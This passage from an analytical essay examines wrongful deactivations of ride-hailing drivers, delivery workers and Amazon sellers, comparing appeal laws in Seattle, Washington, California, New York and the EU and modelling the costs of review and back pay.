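In October 2025 a civil rights group, the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, published an analysis of surveys from 341 removed drivers. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which had collected the surveys, was campaigning for the city's law. Of the 154 respondents who had appealed to Uber, 95% remained locked out, as did 98% of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft.

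The Independent Drivers Guild called the data erroneous and said its own process had returned more than 4,000 New York drivers to work in the previous year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Uber said it had permanently removed fewer than 2% of its drivers in the city in the first half of 2025.

Neither drivers' group is neutral. Khafagy (2025) reports in *Uber-Backed Group Opposes Bill to Protect Drivers From Unfair Deactivations* that the Alliance helped draft the bill and that neither Uber nor the Guild has disclosed how much Uber paid the Guild. Still, the figures can differ without anyone lying, because they describe different groups of drivers.

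The Guild handles many cases that are easy to win. It says drivers with low ratings can get back on the app by completing its course, and that some "permanent" removals are for late vehicle inspections or missing paperwork, which drivers can fix. The review panel that Uber set up with the Guild's input doesn't hear cases involving safety allegations, and Uber makes the final decision in the cases the panel does hear.

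The survey probably missed most of these easy cases, because drivers who were back at work within a week had little reason to answer a survey about being locked out. The ratings support this explanation. Of the surveyed Uber drivers, 74% had a rating of at least 4.8 when they lost access, so at most about a quarter could have been below 4.75, compared with the Guild's figure of nearly half.

Here is a hypothetical half-year that produces all three results. Uber has 80,000 drivers in the city and removes 6,000 of them.

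| | Ratings or paperwork | Complaints or fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers removed | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| Drivers who appeal or fix the problem | 4,500 | 1,200 |
| Drivers who return | 4,400 | 120 |
| Cases the Guild opens | 2,000 | 200 |
| Guild cases that succeed | 1,960 | 20 |

The Guild wins 1,980 of its 2,200 cases, or 90%. Uber permanently removes 1,480 drivers, or 1.9% of the total. The survey could overstate how many drivers stay locked out if it reaches only people who appealed over complaints or fraud, and those who won are half as likely to answer as those who lost. In that case, 95% of respondents would still be locked out, compared with 90% of everyone in that group.

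Uber's figures suggest something like this is happening. In September 2024 it told the city council that it had permanently removed about 1% of its drivers so far that year. That would be about 800 people if all of the city's roughly 80,000 active ride-hailing drivers used Uber. The Guild says it got five times as many drivers reinstated that year, so most of those reinstatements must have been older cases or removals that Uber didn't count as permanent. Uber says the Guild's total could include old cases.

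None of the three figures measures how often Uber is wrong. In the example, 150 or 900 of the 1,500 drivers accused of misconduct or fraud could be innocent without changing any number in the table. The 2% figure is especially easy to misread because it divides removals by all drivers, and a company could remove very few people and still be wrong about most of them.

### Forged documents in Chicago

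Chicago records why companies remove drivers. Knowles and Green (2026) reviewed the city's data in *Uber deactivation blunder* and found that alleged use of fraudulent information or documents accounted for just under 20% of removals in 2024, almost 32% in 2025, and more than 41% in early 2026.

The records don't show which removals were mistakes. Forgery may have become more common, since AI tools make convincing fakes easy to produce, or the companies may have become better at catching it. Stricter checks could also be rejecting more genuine documents. Because these figures are shares of all removals, they would also rise if the companies removed fewer people for other reasons.

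Uber removed Aiesha Knowles, a Chicago-area driver, from its app because it thought her temporary driving licence was fake. The licence was genuine, and she had downloaded it from the Illinois Secretary of State's website. Uber tells drivers to submit original documents and warns against photocopies, scans and screenshots. Those rules make sense for a plastic card but are hard to apply to a licence that the state issues as a file.

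She called Uber about eight times, and the first three representatives told her that an AI system had flagged the licence. She couldn't show it to anyone in person. She lost her electronic appeal, and even her permanent licence didn't help. Uber later said that humans carry out all its fraud reviews and that one had mistakenly judged the document fraudulent. If so, human review didn't solve the problem, perhaps because the reviewer saw the same image that had caused the suspicion. Checking the licence number with the state would probably have settled it in minutes.

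She had been without work for about three months when the television station ABC7 contacted Uber, which restored her account within days. Like the Google and Meta users who got their accounts back through publicity, she succeeded only when the company risked embarrassment. Uber apologized and paid her an estimate of what she could have earned. Three months' earnings at the Colorado average come to about $5,200. If Uber had to pay that for every wrongful removal, it would have a strong reason to check the licence number before removing a driver.

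## Laws that give removed drivers reasons, notice and appeals

Uber paid Aiesha Knowles for her lost months only after a television station took up her case. A law can require such payments for every wrongful removal, or at least require a company to listen to the driver's side. The table compares four attempts to write such rules.

| | Who decides an appeal | Who pays for the review | Who must prove the case | What a wrongly removed driver gets |
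| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle from 2021, then Washington State | A neutral arbitrator or panel, if the two sides can't settle | Partly public funds, for the driver's side | The company | Reinstatement and back pay |
| California, 2020 | The company | The company | Not specified | Not specified |
| New York City, 2026 (blocked) | A city agency or a court | The city, for its own investigations | The company | Reinstatement and back pay |
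| European Union, 2024 | The company | The company | Mostly left to national law | Correction, or compensation if that is impossible |

### Seattle's resolution centre

From July 2021, a Seattle ordinance let ride-hailing drivers challenge a removal with help from a centre run by the Drivers Union. The union's staff interviewed the driver, asked the company for its reasons and tried to settle the dispute. If that failed, the case could go to arbitration. *Deactivation with and without Representation*, a University of Washington study, analysed about 1,400 of the centre's cases up to January 2023, surveyed 134 drivers and held focus groups with 16. The union helped the researchers reach drivers but didn't pay for the study, according to *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023).

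About 80% of the drivers the centre assisted got back on the app. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the rate for drivers who qualified for representation, so the union had probably already screened out many weak cases. More than half of the cases were about minor matters, such as an expired licence or a scan sent in place of an original. Lyft called the method flawed because the study ignored the other ways drivers could ask for a review. That is a fair objection to treating 80% as an error rate, since drivers who quickly got their accounts back from Lyft would have had no reason to visit the centre.

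The effect of representation itself is harder to measure. In the New York survey, only 5% of drivers who appealed to Uber were reinstated, but those drivers mostly faced different accusations, so the Seattle drivers' own comparison is more useful. The Stand's *UW study* (2023), which carries the union's account of the research, reports that 80% of surveyed drivers said they could reach a helpful representative at the centre. Only 23% of those drivers strongly agreed that they could resolve an unjust removal with Uber or Lyft. A centre with more eligible drivers than its staff can represent at once could measure its effect properly by choosing at random whom to represent first.

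One of the centre's early cases shows how a company's own appeal can miss a clerical error. A couple from Gambia bought a $50,000 car to drive in shifts, and the company removed them for fraudulent documents. They found that the mechanic who inspected the car had written its model year as 2021 instead of 2022. According to Drivers Union, they sent a corrected form and explained the mistake, and the company replied that its decision was final. The company had approved the mechanic, and a phone call to him or her would have settled the matter.

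Even the drivers who won were off the app for a median of 111 days, nearly half as long as the typical Chicago driver has been on it. Anwar Abdella had driven for Uber for almost ten years when, by his account, two drunk passengers attacked him. The police soon dropped the case, but Uber took about eleven months to reactivate his account.

### Racial differences in who gets back

The researchers found that the companies removed white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates but were more likely to reinstate drivers of colour. They concluded that removals of drivers of colour more often involved problems that could be resolved.

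This may be right, and prejudiced complaints from riders would produce the same pattern. But a reinstatement rate also depends on which cases reach the centre. Suppose there are two groups of 100 removed drivers. In each group, 60 drivers have paperwork cases that always succeed, and 40 have harder cases that succeed half the time. If everyone in the first group goes to the centre, 80% win. If 30 of the drivers with paperwork cases in the second group resolve them directly with the company, only 70 drivers go to the centre and 71% of them win, even though the companies treated both groups the same when removing them.

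Language could easily have this effect. The researchers said the companies' support channels are particularly hard to use for immigrants whose first language isn't English, and English wasn't the first language of 83% of surveyed drivers. That would still be a racial disparity, but in the companies' appeals rather than their removals, so the remedy would be different.

### The statewide rules

A state law replaced Seattle's ordinance for removals from January 2023 onward. If the union and the company can't settle, a panel that includes a neutral member chosen by both sides decides whether the company had just cause to remove the driver. The panel can award back pay and make binding decisions. The main difference from Europe's dispute bodies for social media is that platforms can ignore those bodies' decisions.

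When companies remove a driver, they must also say that the driver may have a right to appeal with the centre's help. But Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections* lists exclusions, including allegations of discrimination, harassment, assault and deliberate fraud. The law therefore doesn't require companies to defend the removals in which a wrong reinstatement would be most dangerous. A driver whom a passenger falsely accuses of assault loses as much as any other removed driver but has to rely on the company's own appeals process.

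Uber and Lyft backed the state law, but it also set minimum pay for each ride and provided other benefits, so their support doesn't show that they wanted outside appeals.

### California's undefined appeal

In 2020, California voters approved Proposition 22, which let ride-hailing companies treat drivers as independent contractors. In return, the companies promised benefits, including an appeals process for drivers they remove. The measure doesn't define what counts as an appeal.

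Rideshare Drivers United, which surveyed removed drivers in 2023 and says it has about 20,000 members, sued Uber in April 2026. It alleges that Uber never created the appeals process it promised (CalMatters, 2026). According to Hoodline's *California Uber Drivers Say They’re Dumped by App With No Appeal* (2026), drivers describe vague automated notices and boilerplate replies, and the suit seeks back pay and reinstatement for some drivers. Uber's spokeswoman called the suit a publicity stunt and said that Uber already has a clear appeals process (*20,000 Rideshare Drivers Sue Uber Over Prop 22 Appeal Process*).

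Uber says a person evaluates every appeal at its Review Center, while the drivers say the process exists only in name. Both accounts could be true. An appeals process that rejects almost everyone can still satisfy a duty to offer an appeal.

The suit also seeks a much larger penalty, which would require Uber to treat its drivers as employees if it broke the bargain (Bloomberg Government's *Uber Bypasses California Employee Carve-Out Law, Suit Says* (2026)). The threat of losing contractor status would persuade Uber to build whatever process a court considered adequate. Once that process was in place, the threat would give Uber no reason to correct further errors, because the penalty doesn't depend on how many drivers it wrongly removes.

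### New York's just-cause law

New York City's Local Law 52 of 2026 would let Uber and Lyft remove a driver only for just cause, for a genuine economic reason, or when another law requires it. A driver could try to resolve the dispute with the company or ask the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to investigate. If the department found the removal wrongful, the driver could receive back pay and return to the app, according to the New York City Council's *Wrongful deactivation of high-volume for-hire vehicle drivers* (2024). The Council passed the bill 40 to 7, then overrode a veto by Mayor Eric Adams, who had warned of an expensive new bureaucracy.

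The law could be expensive to enforce. An opinion piece against it in Reason, a libertarian magazine, says the city planned a $73.4 million compliance office with hundreds of staff. The piece estimates that Uber and Lyft together remove just under 900 drivers, based on Uber's rate of about 1%. If the $73.4 million were a yearly budget, it would come to about $82,000 per driver. The law would also cover removals back to 2019, and Uber says 12,000 of those drivers could come forward. Spread over both the old cases and the 900 new ones, the cost would be about $5,700 each. By comparison, Seattle's centre got 140 accounts restored in its first six months with two full-time lawyers, two part-time lawyers and two paralegals, alongside its driver representatives.

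### The argument about dangerous drivers

Uber says New York City's law would shield people who behave dangerously and would cause the company "immediate and irreparable harm" by damaging its reputation (Insurance Journal, *Uber Sues New York City Over 'Reckless' Driver Protection Law*, 2026). Much of the dispute is about the 14 days' notice drivers would normally get.

In the earlier example, keeping a guilty driver costs the company $5,000 on average and passengers another $15,000. Spread evenly over a year, that comes to about $770 every two weeks. An innocent driver earns $800 in two weeks, so a two-week notice period is worth having only if at least about half of the drivers who receive it are innocent. If a document has expired, the danger is close to zero, and notice gives the driver time to fix the problem. But notice is a poor way to protect innocent drivers accused of misconduct,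 because back pay could replace the same $800 without leaving anyone dangerous on the road.

The law has an exception for serious cases, but people disagree about its scope. The Council's summary says companies could act immediately against account sharing, fraud, violence, sexual harassment and discrimination. The Reason article says the exception for egregious conduct covers only "*imminent* danger to other persons", and that the Council rejected wording about conduct that endangers others. Under that narrower reading, several complaints of reckless driving might not qualify.

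### Judge Woods's injunction

On 21 July, a week before the law was due to take effect, Judge Gregory Woods of the federal court in Manhattan issued a preliminary injunction against it. The companies had raised free speech and due process claims, but he based the ruling on the Contracts Clause of the US Constitution, which limits how far states and cities can interfere with existing contracts.

Woods had set out the test in an earlier case about limits on delivery apps' commissions, *DoorDash, Inc., et al., v. City of New York* (Woods, 2023). A court considers whether the law substantially impairs a contract, whether it has a significant and legitimate public purpose, and whether its means are reasonable and necessary. In July, Woods found that Uber and Lyft would probably show that Local Law 52 "substantially impairs" their contracts with drivers (Mealey's, *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber,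 Lyft*, 2026). Wiessner quotes from the opinion, in which Woods wrote that the law "protects a narrow class of drivers" and doesn't advance the broader interest that such a severe impairment requires.

The number of drivers removed seems a weak measure of how many people the law would benefit, because any of the city's roughly 80,000 ride-hailing drivers could lose their living to a false complaint. If the prospect of outside review made the companies more careful, as in Shavell's model of appeals, the law could help many drivers who never have to use it. The small number of removals is a better argument against spending $73.4 million.

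The city has appealed, and a group of unions and workers' advocates has asked the Second Circuit appeals court to lift the block, arguing that Woods was wrong to impose it (Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*). The injunction is based on a prediction about who will win, not a final judgment, and it remains in force during the appeal.

### Delivery workers

New York has a companion law for delivery workers, Local Law 34, due to take effect in January. It requires companies to give reasons for removing a worker, try warnings or lesser penalties first, and allow an independent appeal. Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued on 28 October to stop it, according to *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (Lebowitz, 2026). Amazon points out that a court has already blocked a nearly identical law. The city's commissioner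 for worker protection says the city will defend Local Law 34.

This law would be harder to dismiss as protecting only a few people. Instacart says it removed about 600 of its 12,000 workers (5%) in the past year, and Amazon says it removed about 2,100 of 73,400 (2.9%). Together, that is three times the estimated number of ride-hailing drivers removed. Groups that represent the workers also say that the fear of removal makes couriers ride faster, which endangers other people on the street. If so, a careless removal policy also harms people who have no contract with the company.

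The companies also object to giving reasons. Uber says couriers could use the details to evade its fraud detection, and Instacart says even "limited detail" can reveal which customer complained. Both risks are real, and the second is greater when a shopper made only one delivery that day. They are reasons to limit what the courier sees, but the companies could still show everything to an outside reviewer in confidence, as British banks can with the Financial Ombudsman Service.

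Since January 2025, a similar law in Seattle has required companies to investigate before removing a delivery worker, give 14 days' notice except in cases of egregious misconduct, and hand over the records they relied on (City of Seattle). The law also bars removals based solely on average customer ratings, according to Uber. A federal judge refused to block the law, as Kroman reports in *Judge allows Seattle driver deactivation law to go into effect*, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court later upheld it (Legal Newsline). That case was about free speech, so it doesn't contradict Woods's ruling on contracts.

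The effects have been small so far. Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* reports that 249 workers had asked the city about the law and city staff had helped more than 30 of them get back to work. This may be partly because, until the end of May 2027, the city can check only whether a company followed the right procedure (Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Deactivation Compliant*). Until then, it can do little about a company that gives proper notice but removes someone for a bad reason.

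### Europe's rule that a person must decide

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, bars companies from letting software make the final decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The company must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect and name someone the worker can discuss it with. If the worker asks for a review, the company has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it within two weeks or, if it can't, pay compensation. These duties cover self-employed workers as well as employees.

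Requiring a human decision may achieve less than it seems to. Uber said that a person had judged Knowles's genuine licence a forgery, which would have met this requirement. The time limit looks more useful. If companies kept to it, a wrongly removed driver would lose a few weeks' income instead of the 111 days' income that was typical in Seattle. The directive also requires the company to change the system, or stop using it, if that is necessary to avoid similar decisions. One successful appeal could then help many drivers who never complained, unlike an order to restore a single account.

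The company still reviews its own decision, and the directive leaves penalties largely to national law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the necessary rules. Spain had gone further on one point in 2021, when it began to presume that delivery couriers are employees. A Spanish courier can therefore challenge a removal in court as an unfair dismissal, but the employer can usually pay compensation instead of taking the courier back.

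### What back pay does to the company's calculation

Under Seattle's rules, back pay is the driver's average daily earnings in the 12 weeks before the removal, multiplied by the number of days off the app, plus 12% annual interest. For a driver who earned $400 a week and was locked out for 111 days, that is about $6,340, plus a little over $100 in interest.

If the company neither supplies the driver's earnings records nor accepts the driver's own, the rate is $200 a day, or $22,200 in this case. Withholding the records would more than triple the bill. The rule discourages withholding only when the driver earns less than $200 a day, since the company would save money by withholding the records of anyone who earns more.

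The next table uses the company from the last section, at a time when drivers are plentiful and losing one costs it $120. The company receives 100 appeals, and we assume 30 are justified. As before, a review costs $25 and finds 80% of errors. The reviewer also reinstates 5% of the guilty drivers, and each one reinstated costs the company $5,000. We leave out interest and assume a prompt review avoids the whole payment.

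| Share of wrongly removed drivers who would recover back pay | Company's average loss from a wrong removal | Company's gain from reviewing 100 appeals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $120 | −$17,100 |
| 10% | $754 | −$1,900 |
| 30% | $2,022 | +$28,500 |
| 50% | $3,290 | +$59,000 |

Hearing appeals benefits the company if, without them, at least about 11% of wrongly removed drivers would recover $6,340 each. Back pay grows by $400 for every week of delay, so it gives the company a reason to act quickly, which a flat fee would not.

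Actual payments have been smaller. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues report that more than 1,400 drivers in Washington got their accounts back under the two laws and that drivers recovered about $3.5 million. That is roughly $2,500 for each reinstated driver. Some of these drivers probably got nothing because their paperwork really had expired, and others may have settled for less to get back to work. At $2,500 per driver, the company in the example would gain from reviewing appeals if about 29% of wrongly removed drivers were paid.

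That share depends partly on how easy it is to claim. A driver who is locked out of the app often can't see past earnings, and the union's staff used to copy them from screenshots into a spreadsheet. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built software that collects the records and calculates the claim, which could cut the work per case from about three hours to under five minutes. When each claim takes less time, the same staff can bring more of them, which raises the company's expected cost of a wrong removal without any change in the law. The software's problems included security warnings from the platforms that frightened some drivers.

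### Could these laws keep dangerous drivers on the road?

Back pay also affects whom the company removes. If every wrongly removed driver recovered $6,340, the company would do best to remove a driver only when the chance of guilt exceeded 56%. The best threshold for society, which includes the harm to passengers, is about 24%. Full back pay would make the company too lenient, so a law that guarantees it should also make companies pay for more of the harm to passengers. If only 30% of wronged drivers were paid, the company's threshold would be 29%, which happens to be close to the best one for society.

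A company can reduce the risk by suspending the driver at once and investigating quickly. If the investigation takes two weeks and the driver is innocent, the company owes $800. New York's exception for serious accusations is similar, because the driver can still challenge the removal afterwards. Washington's exclusions protect passengers equally well but give the accused driver no outside appeal.

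Uber says that Seattle's law for delivery workers has let problem couriers stay longer and has harmed thousands of orders. This is plausible because the law removes one of the cheapest ways to spot those couriers. Uber could make the claim much more convincing by publishing complaint rates for Seattle and similar nearby cities, before and after January 2025. The result might not apply to passenger rides, though, because a late or missing dinner is a much smaller loss than an assault.

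### Could they make companies admit fewer drivers?

A company that finds it expensive to remove drivers might admit fewer. Suppose it removes 2% of new drivers, a third of them wrongly, and each wrongly removed driver recovers $6,340. This adds about $42 to the expected cost of each new driver. When drivers are plentiful, a newcomer who stays for eight months brings in only about $350 of extra commission, because other drivers would have taken most of her trips anyway. Recruiting her costs $100, so the $42 would use up about a sixth of the remaining $250. That probably wouldn't change the decision about a typical applicant, but it might for someone with an old accident on her record.

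Washington has had these protections longer than anywhere else in the country, yet drivers there complain that companies admit too many drivers rather than too few. In February 2026 they rallied outside Uber's Seattle offices to demand that Uber and Lyft stop "flooding" the streets with new drivers (The Stand (2026)). Their union's report, *Empty Miles* (2026), draws on 952,940 trips between 2019 and 2024 and finds a steep rise in the miles Uber drivers cover without a passenger. The union wants less competition for its members, and the report doesn't isolate the effect of the appeals law. But if the law did discourage companies from admitting drivers, something else outweighed that effect. One possibility is the state's pay rule, which sets a minimum for each ride, so an extra driver waiting for work costs the company almost nothing.

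The companies could also become more selective about which drivers they accept while the total number of drivers stays the same. An applicant rejected because of a background check error loses the same job as a driver removed for one, but has no past earnings from which to calculate back pay. Regulators could look for greater selectivity by tracking how many applicants the companies reject, and why, before and after a law takes effect.

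## Online sellers suspended by marketplaces

Passengers book a ride rather than a particular driver, so Uber can usually send someone else. An online marketplace can replace some of its sellers just as easily, but others are very hard to replace. If Amazon wrongly suspends one of twenty shops selling the same phone charger, customers buy from another shop and Amazon still earns its commission. If it wrongly suspends the only maker of a popular toy, some shoppers will buy the toy elsewhere.

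Amazon depends heavily on its sellers as a group. PPC Land's *75,000 Amazon sellers hit $1M in 2025 and AI made it possible* (2026) reports that independent sellers account for more than 60% of Amazon's sales and that American sellers averaged over $375,000 each in sales in 2025. A seller of that size would lose about $31,000 in sales during a month's suspension.

### How a seller loses an account

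Amazon gives each seller an Account Health Rating between 0 and 1,000. Policy violations lower the rating, while completed orders and resolved violations raise it. Under its US seller agreement, Amazon can suspend or close an account immediately if the rating falls below a threshold. It can do the same if it suspects fraud, or if its controls identify that the seller's activity might harm customers, other sellers or Amazon's own interests. For other serious breaches, the seller normally gets seven days to fix the problem.

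Some accusations come from competitors. Amazon's *EU DSA Risk Assessment Report* acknowledges that some rights owners submit abusive notices to harm their rivals, and says trained investigators check infringement claims. Shops that offer the same product have an obvious motive to submit such notices, since they pick up a suspended shop's sales.

Amazon promises to tell sellers the reason for a suspension and any options for appeal, unless this would hinder a fraud investigation or help the seller get around Amazon's safeguards. As with bank closures, an honest seller suspected of fraud may therefore get no explanation.

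In Europe, a seller suspended by Amazon can fix the violation and appeal, or dispute the decision and ask Amazon to review it. The second option suits a seller who can prove with supplier invoices that the goods were genuine.

### The seller's money and stock

Amazon collects buyers' payments before passing them on, so it can hold back money from a seller's past sales as well as stop new ones. Its agreement with sellers allows it to withhold payments for as long as it sees a risk of refunds, claims or other losses. It can keep the money permanently if it decides that the account was used for fraud or might cause harm. The seller can appeal, but is eligible for payment only if the appeal succeeds.

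Holding some money back makes sense, because buyers may ask for refunds weeks after a dishonest seller has gone. But if a marketplace keeps the money permanently, it can profit from a mistaken suspension, as an insurer can from wrongly denying a claim. Suppose an Amazon seller takes $30,000 a month and pays a 15% commission. By keeping two weeks of the seller's sales, less commission, Amazon would hold $11,900. It would lose only $4,500 in commission if all the seller's customers bought off the site for a month. The reviewer of an appeal therefore works for the company that would have to pay out. This doesn't show that Amazon suspends anyone to keep their money, which would be a reckless policy for a company that needs sellers to trust it.

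Sellers who store goods in Amazon's warehouses also can't sell that stock on Amazon during a suspension, and some of the warehouse terms still bind them after the account closes. Even a seller who gets the goods back has to pay to move them and find other buyers, whereas a removed driver still has the car. Christmas stock loses much of its value if this takes until January.

The agreement also keeps Amazon's legal cost for a mistake low. It excludes claims for lost profit and caps Amazon's total liability at what the seller paid for the service over the previous six months. For the seller above, the cap is $27,000.

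### A reseller and a brand

The table compares three sellers. We assume a 15% commission, which the marketplace loses for three months until other sellers make up the missing sales. Keeping a counterfeiter costs the marketplace $5,000 in refunds, legal trouble and lost trust. A review costs $50, finds 80% of errors and wrongly reinstates 5% of guilty sellers.

| Seller | Monthly sales | Share of sales that leaves the site | Marketplace's loss from a wrong suspension | Suspend if the chance of guilt exceeds | Review appeals if the justified share exceeds |
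| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reseller of a common charger | $30,000 | 5% | $675 | 12% | 38% |
| Brand with no close substitute | $30,000 | 60% | $8,100 | 62% | 4% |
| Small brand with no close substitute | $1,000 | 60% | $270 | 5% | 64% |

The first two sellers bring in the same commission, but counterfeiting should have to be five times as likely before the marketplace suspends the brand. The small brand fares worst, even though nobody else makes its product, because the marketplace would lose little commission by suspending it. This result assumes that all counterfeiters are equally costly. If a small counterfeiter cost only $500, the marketplace should suspend the small brand when the probability of counterfeiting is above 35%, and review its appeals if at least 31% were justified.

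A marketplace can also compete with the sellers it hosts. The Bundeskartellamt (2019), Germany's competition authority, found that Amazon's own retail business made 40–45% of sales by value on amazon.de in 2018. If the charger reseller's customers buy from Amazon itself, Amazon may earn more on those sales than the commission it lost, in which case the mistake would cost it nothing.

### Warnings for sellers with many orders

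Amazon's *Account Health Assurance* programme gives some sellers a chance to respond before Amazon suspends them. Their accounts stay open as long as they respond within 72 hours and work with Amazon's staff to resolve the problem. The programme covers professional sellers in the United States and Canada who have kept a rating of at least 250 for six months, with no more than ten days below it. Amazon can still suspend them immediately for suspected fraud or other harmful conduct. Other professional sellers can phone the same support team, but Amazon doesn't promise to keep their accounts open in the meantime.

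When the programme began, many sellers complained that the threshold excluded those with fewer orders, according to EcommerceBytes' *New Amazon Seller Protection Praised but Exposes the Haves and Have Nots* (2022). One seller who qualified said it "completely screws a ton of quality sellers". These complaints don't establish how many good sellers were excluded, but under Amazon's terms the rating does rise with the number of orders a seller has fulfilled in the last 180 days, and Amazon says a seasonal business can fall below 250 without breaking any rule.

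Amazon told EcommerceBytes that the programme is free, so sellers don't buy this protection directly. These terms don't specify whether a paid account manager can get an appeal read sooner.

Rewarding order volume looks like Meta's extra review for prominent accounts, since busy sellers bring in more commission. But a long record of orders with few violations is also good evidence of honesty, which a fair system would consider. The published terms contain nothing about how easily shoppers could find the same product elsewhere, so a busy charger reseller can qualify when the only maker of an unusual tool does not. The programme is therefore better evidence that Amazon protects sellers who bring in revenue or have a proven record than that it protects sellers who are hard to replace.

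### Many suspensions and no error rate

Amazon permanently blocked more than 250,000 seller accounts in 2018 and temporarily blocked over 30,000, according to the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority. The main reason given was fraud, along with counterfeits and other violations of intellectual property. The authority also counted more than 300,000 active sellers on amazon.de. These figures don't show what share of sellers Amazon blocked, because the authority didn't say which marketplaces the blocked accounts came from, and many may have belonged to fraudsters who opened several accounts and barely sold anything. The authority also didn't report how many sellers appealed or got their accounts back.

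There seems to be no public figure for the share of suspended sellers that Amazon reinstates, even in its later disclosures. According to Amazon's *Rapport 2024 relatif aux vendeurs partenaires européens*, complaints made up 7.1% of all contacts from EU sellers that year, but that share would fall if sellers asked more routine questions. Amazon does count the complaints in which it reversed its decision, and lists that count among the data it offers to vetted researchers.

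Even that figure wouldn't be an error rate. Rechecking 400 randomly chosen suspensions would give a good estimate of the error rate. At $50 each, the rechecks would cost $20,000, which is less than the average American seller's monthly sales.

### What Amazon conceded in Germany

In November 2018, after many complaints from sellers, the Bundeskartellamt began to investigate whether Amazon was abusing a dominant position. At the time, Amazon's terms let it close or block an account immediately without giving a reason. In July 2019, Amazon agreed to change its terms, and the authority ended the case.

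Amazon now had to give sellers 30 days' notice of an ordinary termination. It also had to give reasons when it blocked an account or closed one over an alleged violation, though according to the law firm KJK, Amazon could still withhold reasons that would help dishonest sellers work out how its controls operate. Amazon also accepted liability for intentional or grossly negligent breaches of its main obligations. European sellers could sue outside Luxembourg under certain conditions, which matters to a small shop that can't afford a foreign lawsuit.

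The changes applied to Amazon's marketplaces worldwide, so one regulator secured reasons for suspensions on behalf of sellers who would never have brought a case themselves. But under the US agreement, Amazon has to give 30 days' notice only when it ends the relationship for its own convenience, so a seller it wrongly accuses of fraud can still lose the account overnight.

The old terms also required sellers to get Amazon's written approval before speaking publicly about their business relationship with it. The Bundeskartellamt said Amazon would significantly reduce this clause, but the US agreement still forbids "any public statement related to the Services" without advance permission. Publicity worked for several of the users and drivers in earlier sections after their appeals had failed, but a seller who follows this rule can't seek it without Amazon's permission.

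### Europe's rules for platforms and businesses

Since July 2020, the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation has made similar duties law for marketplaces, app stores and other platforms that connect businesses with consumers. *The German Amazon Marketplace Agreement Case*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld, notes that the German changes mirror the Regulation's rule on notice. The last column shows what would happen under a proposal to repeal the Regulation.

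| Duty | What the platform or government must do | Under the repeal proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons and notice | Explain a suspension by the time it takes effect, and a full termination 30 days ahead | Stays until the end of 2032 |
| Internal complaints | Handle businesses' complaints and publish figures on them | Stays until the end of 2032 |
| Mediation | Name at least two outside mediators | Ends |
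| Enforcement | Each EU country must enforce the rules | Stays until the end of 2032 |

The notice period has exceptions, including one for repeated breaches of the platform's terms. Small platforms don't have to provide a complaints system or mediators.

Compliance has been patchy. In a 2022 survey of businesses that use platforms, 15% of those whose accounts or products had been restricted said they received no explanation. Among businesses that used a platform's complaints system, 43% said it fully solved their problem and another 48% said it partly did. But these figures include complaints about technical faults and billing, and businesses with more serious complaints reported more trouble.

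Mediation is still rare. In one sample of 179 medium and large platforms, only 25 named two mediators in their terms. Amazon uses the Centre for Effective Dispute Resolution, a London body that recorded 30 platform cases in the first few years of the rules. Social media users took nearly 15,000 disputes to outside bodies in six months, though there are far more of them than sellers and they usually pay nothing.

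CEDR's *Amazon Platform to Business Mediation Scheme* (2025) helps explain why sellers might not seek mediation. A seller must first exhaust Amazon's complaints process and get a code confirming that Amazon agrees to the mediation. The seller and Amazon then each pay half of a €538 fee, and the seller gets its half back if the mediator recommends that Amazon act. Amazon doesn't have to follow the recommendation. CEDR says the process takes 50 to 60 days. A seller with $30,000 in monthly sales would lose about $55,000 in sales if it were suspended for that long.

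Amazon pays its €269 fee whether it wins or loses. According to the rules, CEDR refunds the seller's fee if the seller wins, so unless Amazon reimburses CEDR, CEDR keeps twice as much when it sides with Amazon. There is no sign that this affects CEDR's decisions, but making Amazon pay the refund would remove the doubt and give Amazon a small reason to settle.

### The proposed repeal

The European Commission proposed repealing the Regulation in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission thinks the DSA has made much of the Regulation redundant, according to Göhsl (2026) in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*. But in its DSA risk assessment, Amazon argues that the DSA identifies no risks to traders that the Regulation doesn't already address, an argument it will have to replace if the Regulation is repealed.

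Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands oppose a full repeal of the P2B Regulation. Their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* warns that businesses would eventually lose their notice period and that national regulators would lose the power to step in. The paper also notes that the DSA's complaints system covers only illegal content and alleged breaches of a platform's terms.

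That last gap is fairly narrow for suspended sellers, because most suspensions are over alleged breaches of the terms. Losing the notice period would matter more to a seller who faces termination and needs time to sell off stock, while losing the mediation duty would matter least, because few platforms obey it.

The repeal was still some way from becoming law last summer. In late June, two committees of the European Parliament published a joint draft report on the package, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Göhsl expects the package to pass, but notes that the EU's Digital Markets Act borrows definitions from the Regulation and would also need amending.

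### The case for acting first

Marketplaces have a good argument for suspending sellers before hearing them out. A seller of fakes who gets 30 days' notice can keep selling fakes during that time, and a refund doesn't help someone whose counterfeit charger has started a fire. Amazon says bad actors can get past one-time checks, so it keeps monitoring sellers after verifying their identity papers, bank statements and addresses.

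Suppose a counterfeiter sells another $30,000 of goods during the notice period and buyers lose half of that, or $15,000. An honest seller with the same sales and a 10% profit margin would lose $3,000 from a month's suspension. Notice is worth giving only if at least 83% of the sellers who get it are innocent ($15,000 / ($15,000 + $3,000)). The figure would be lower if the honest seller also lost regular customers because of the suspension, and higher for goods that can injure people.

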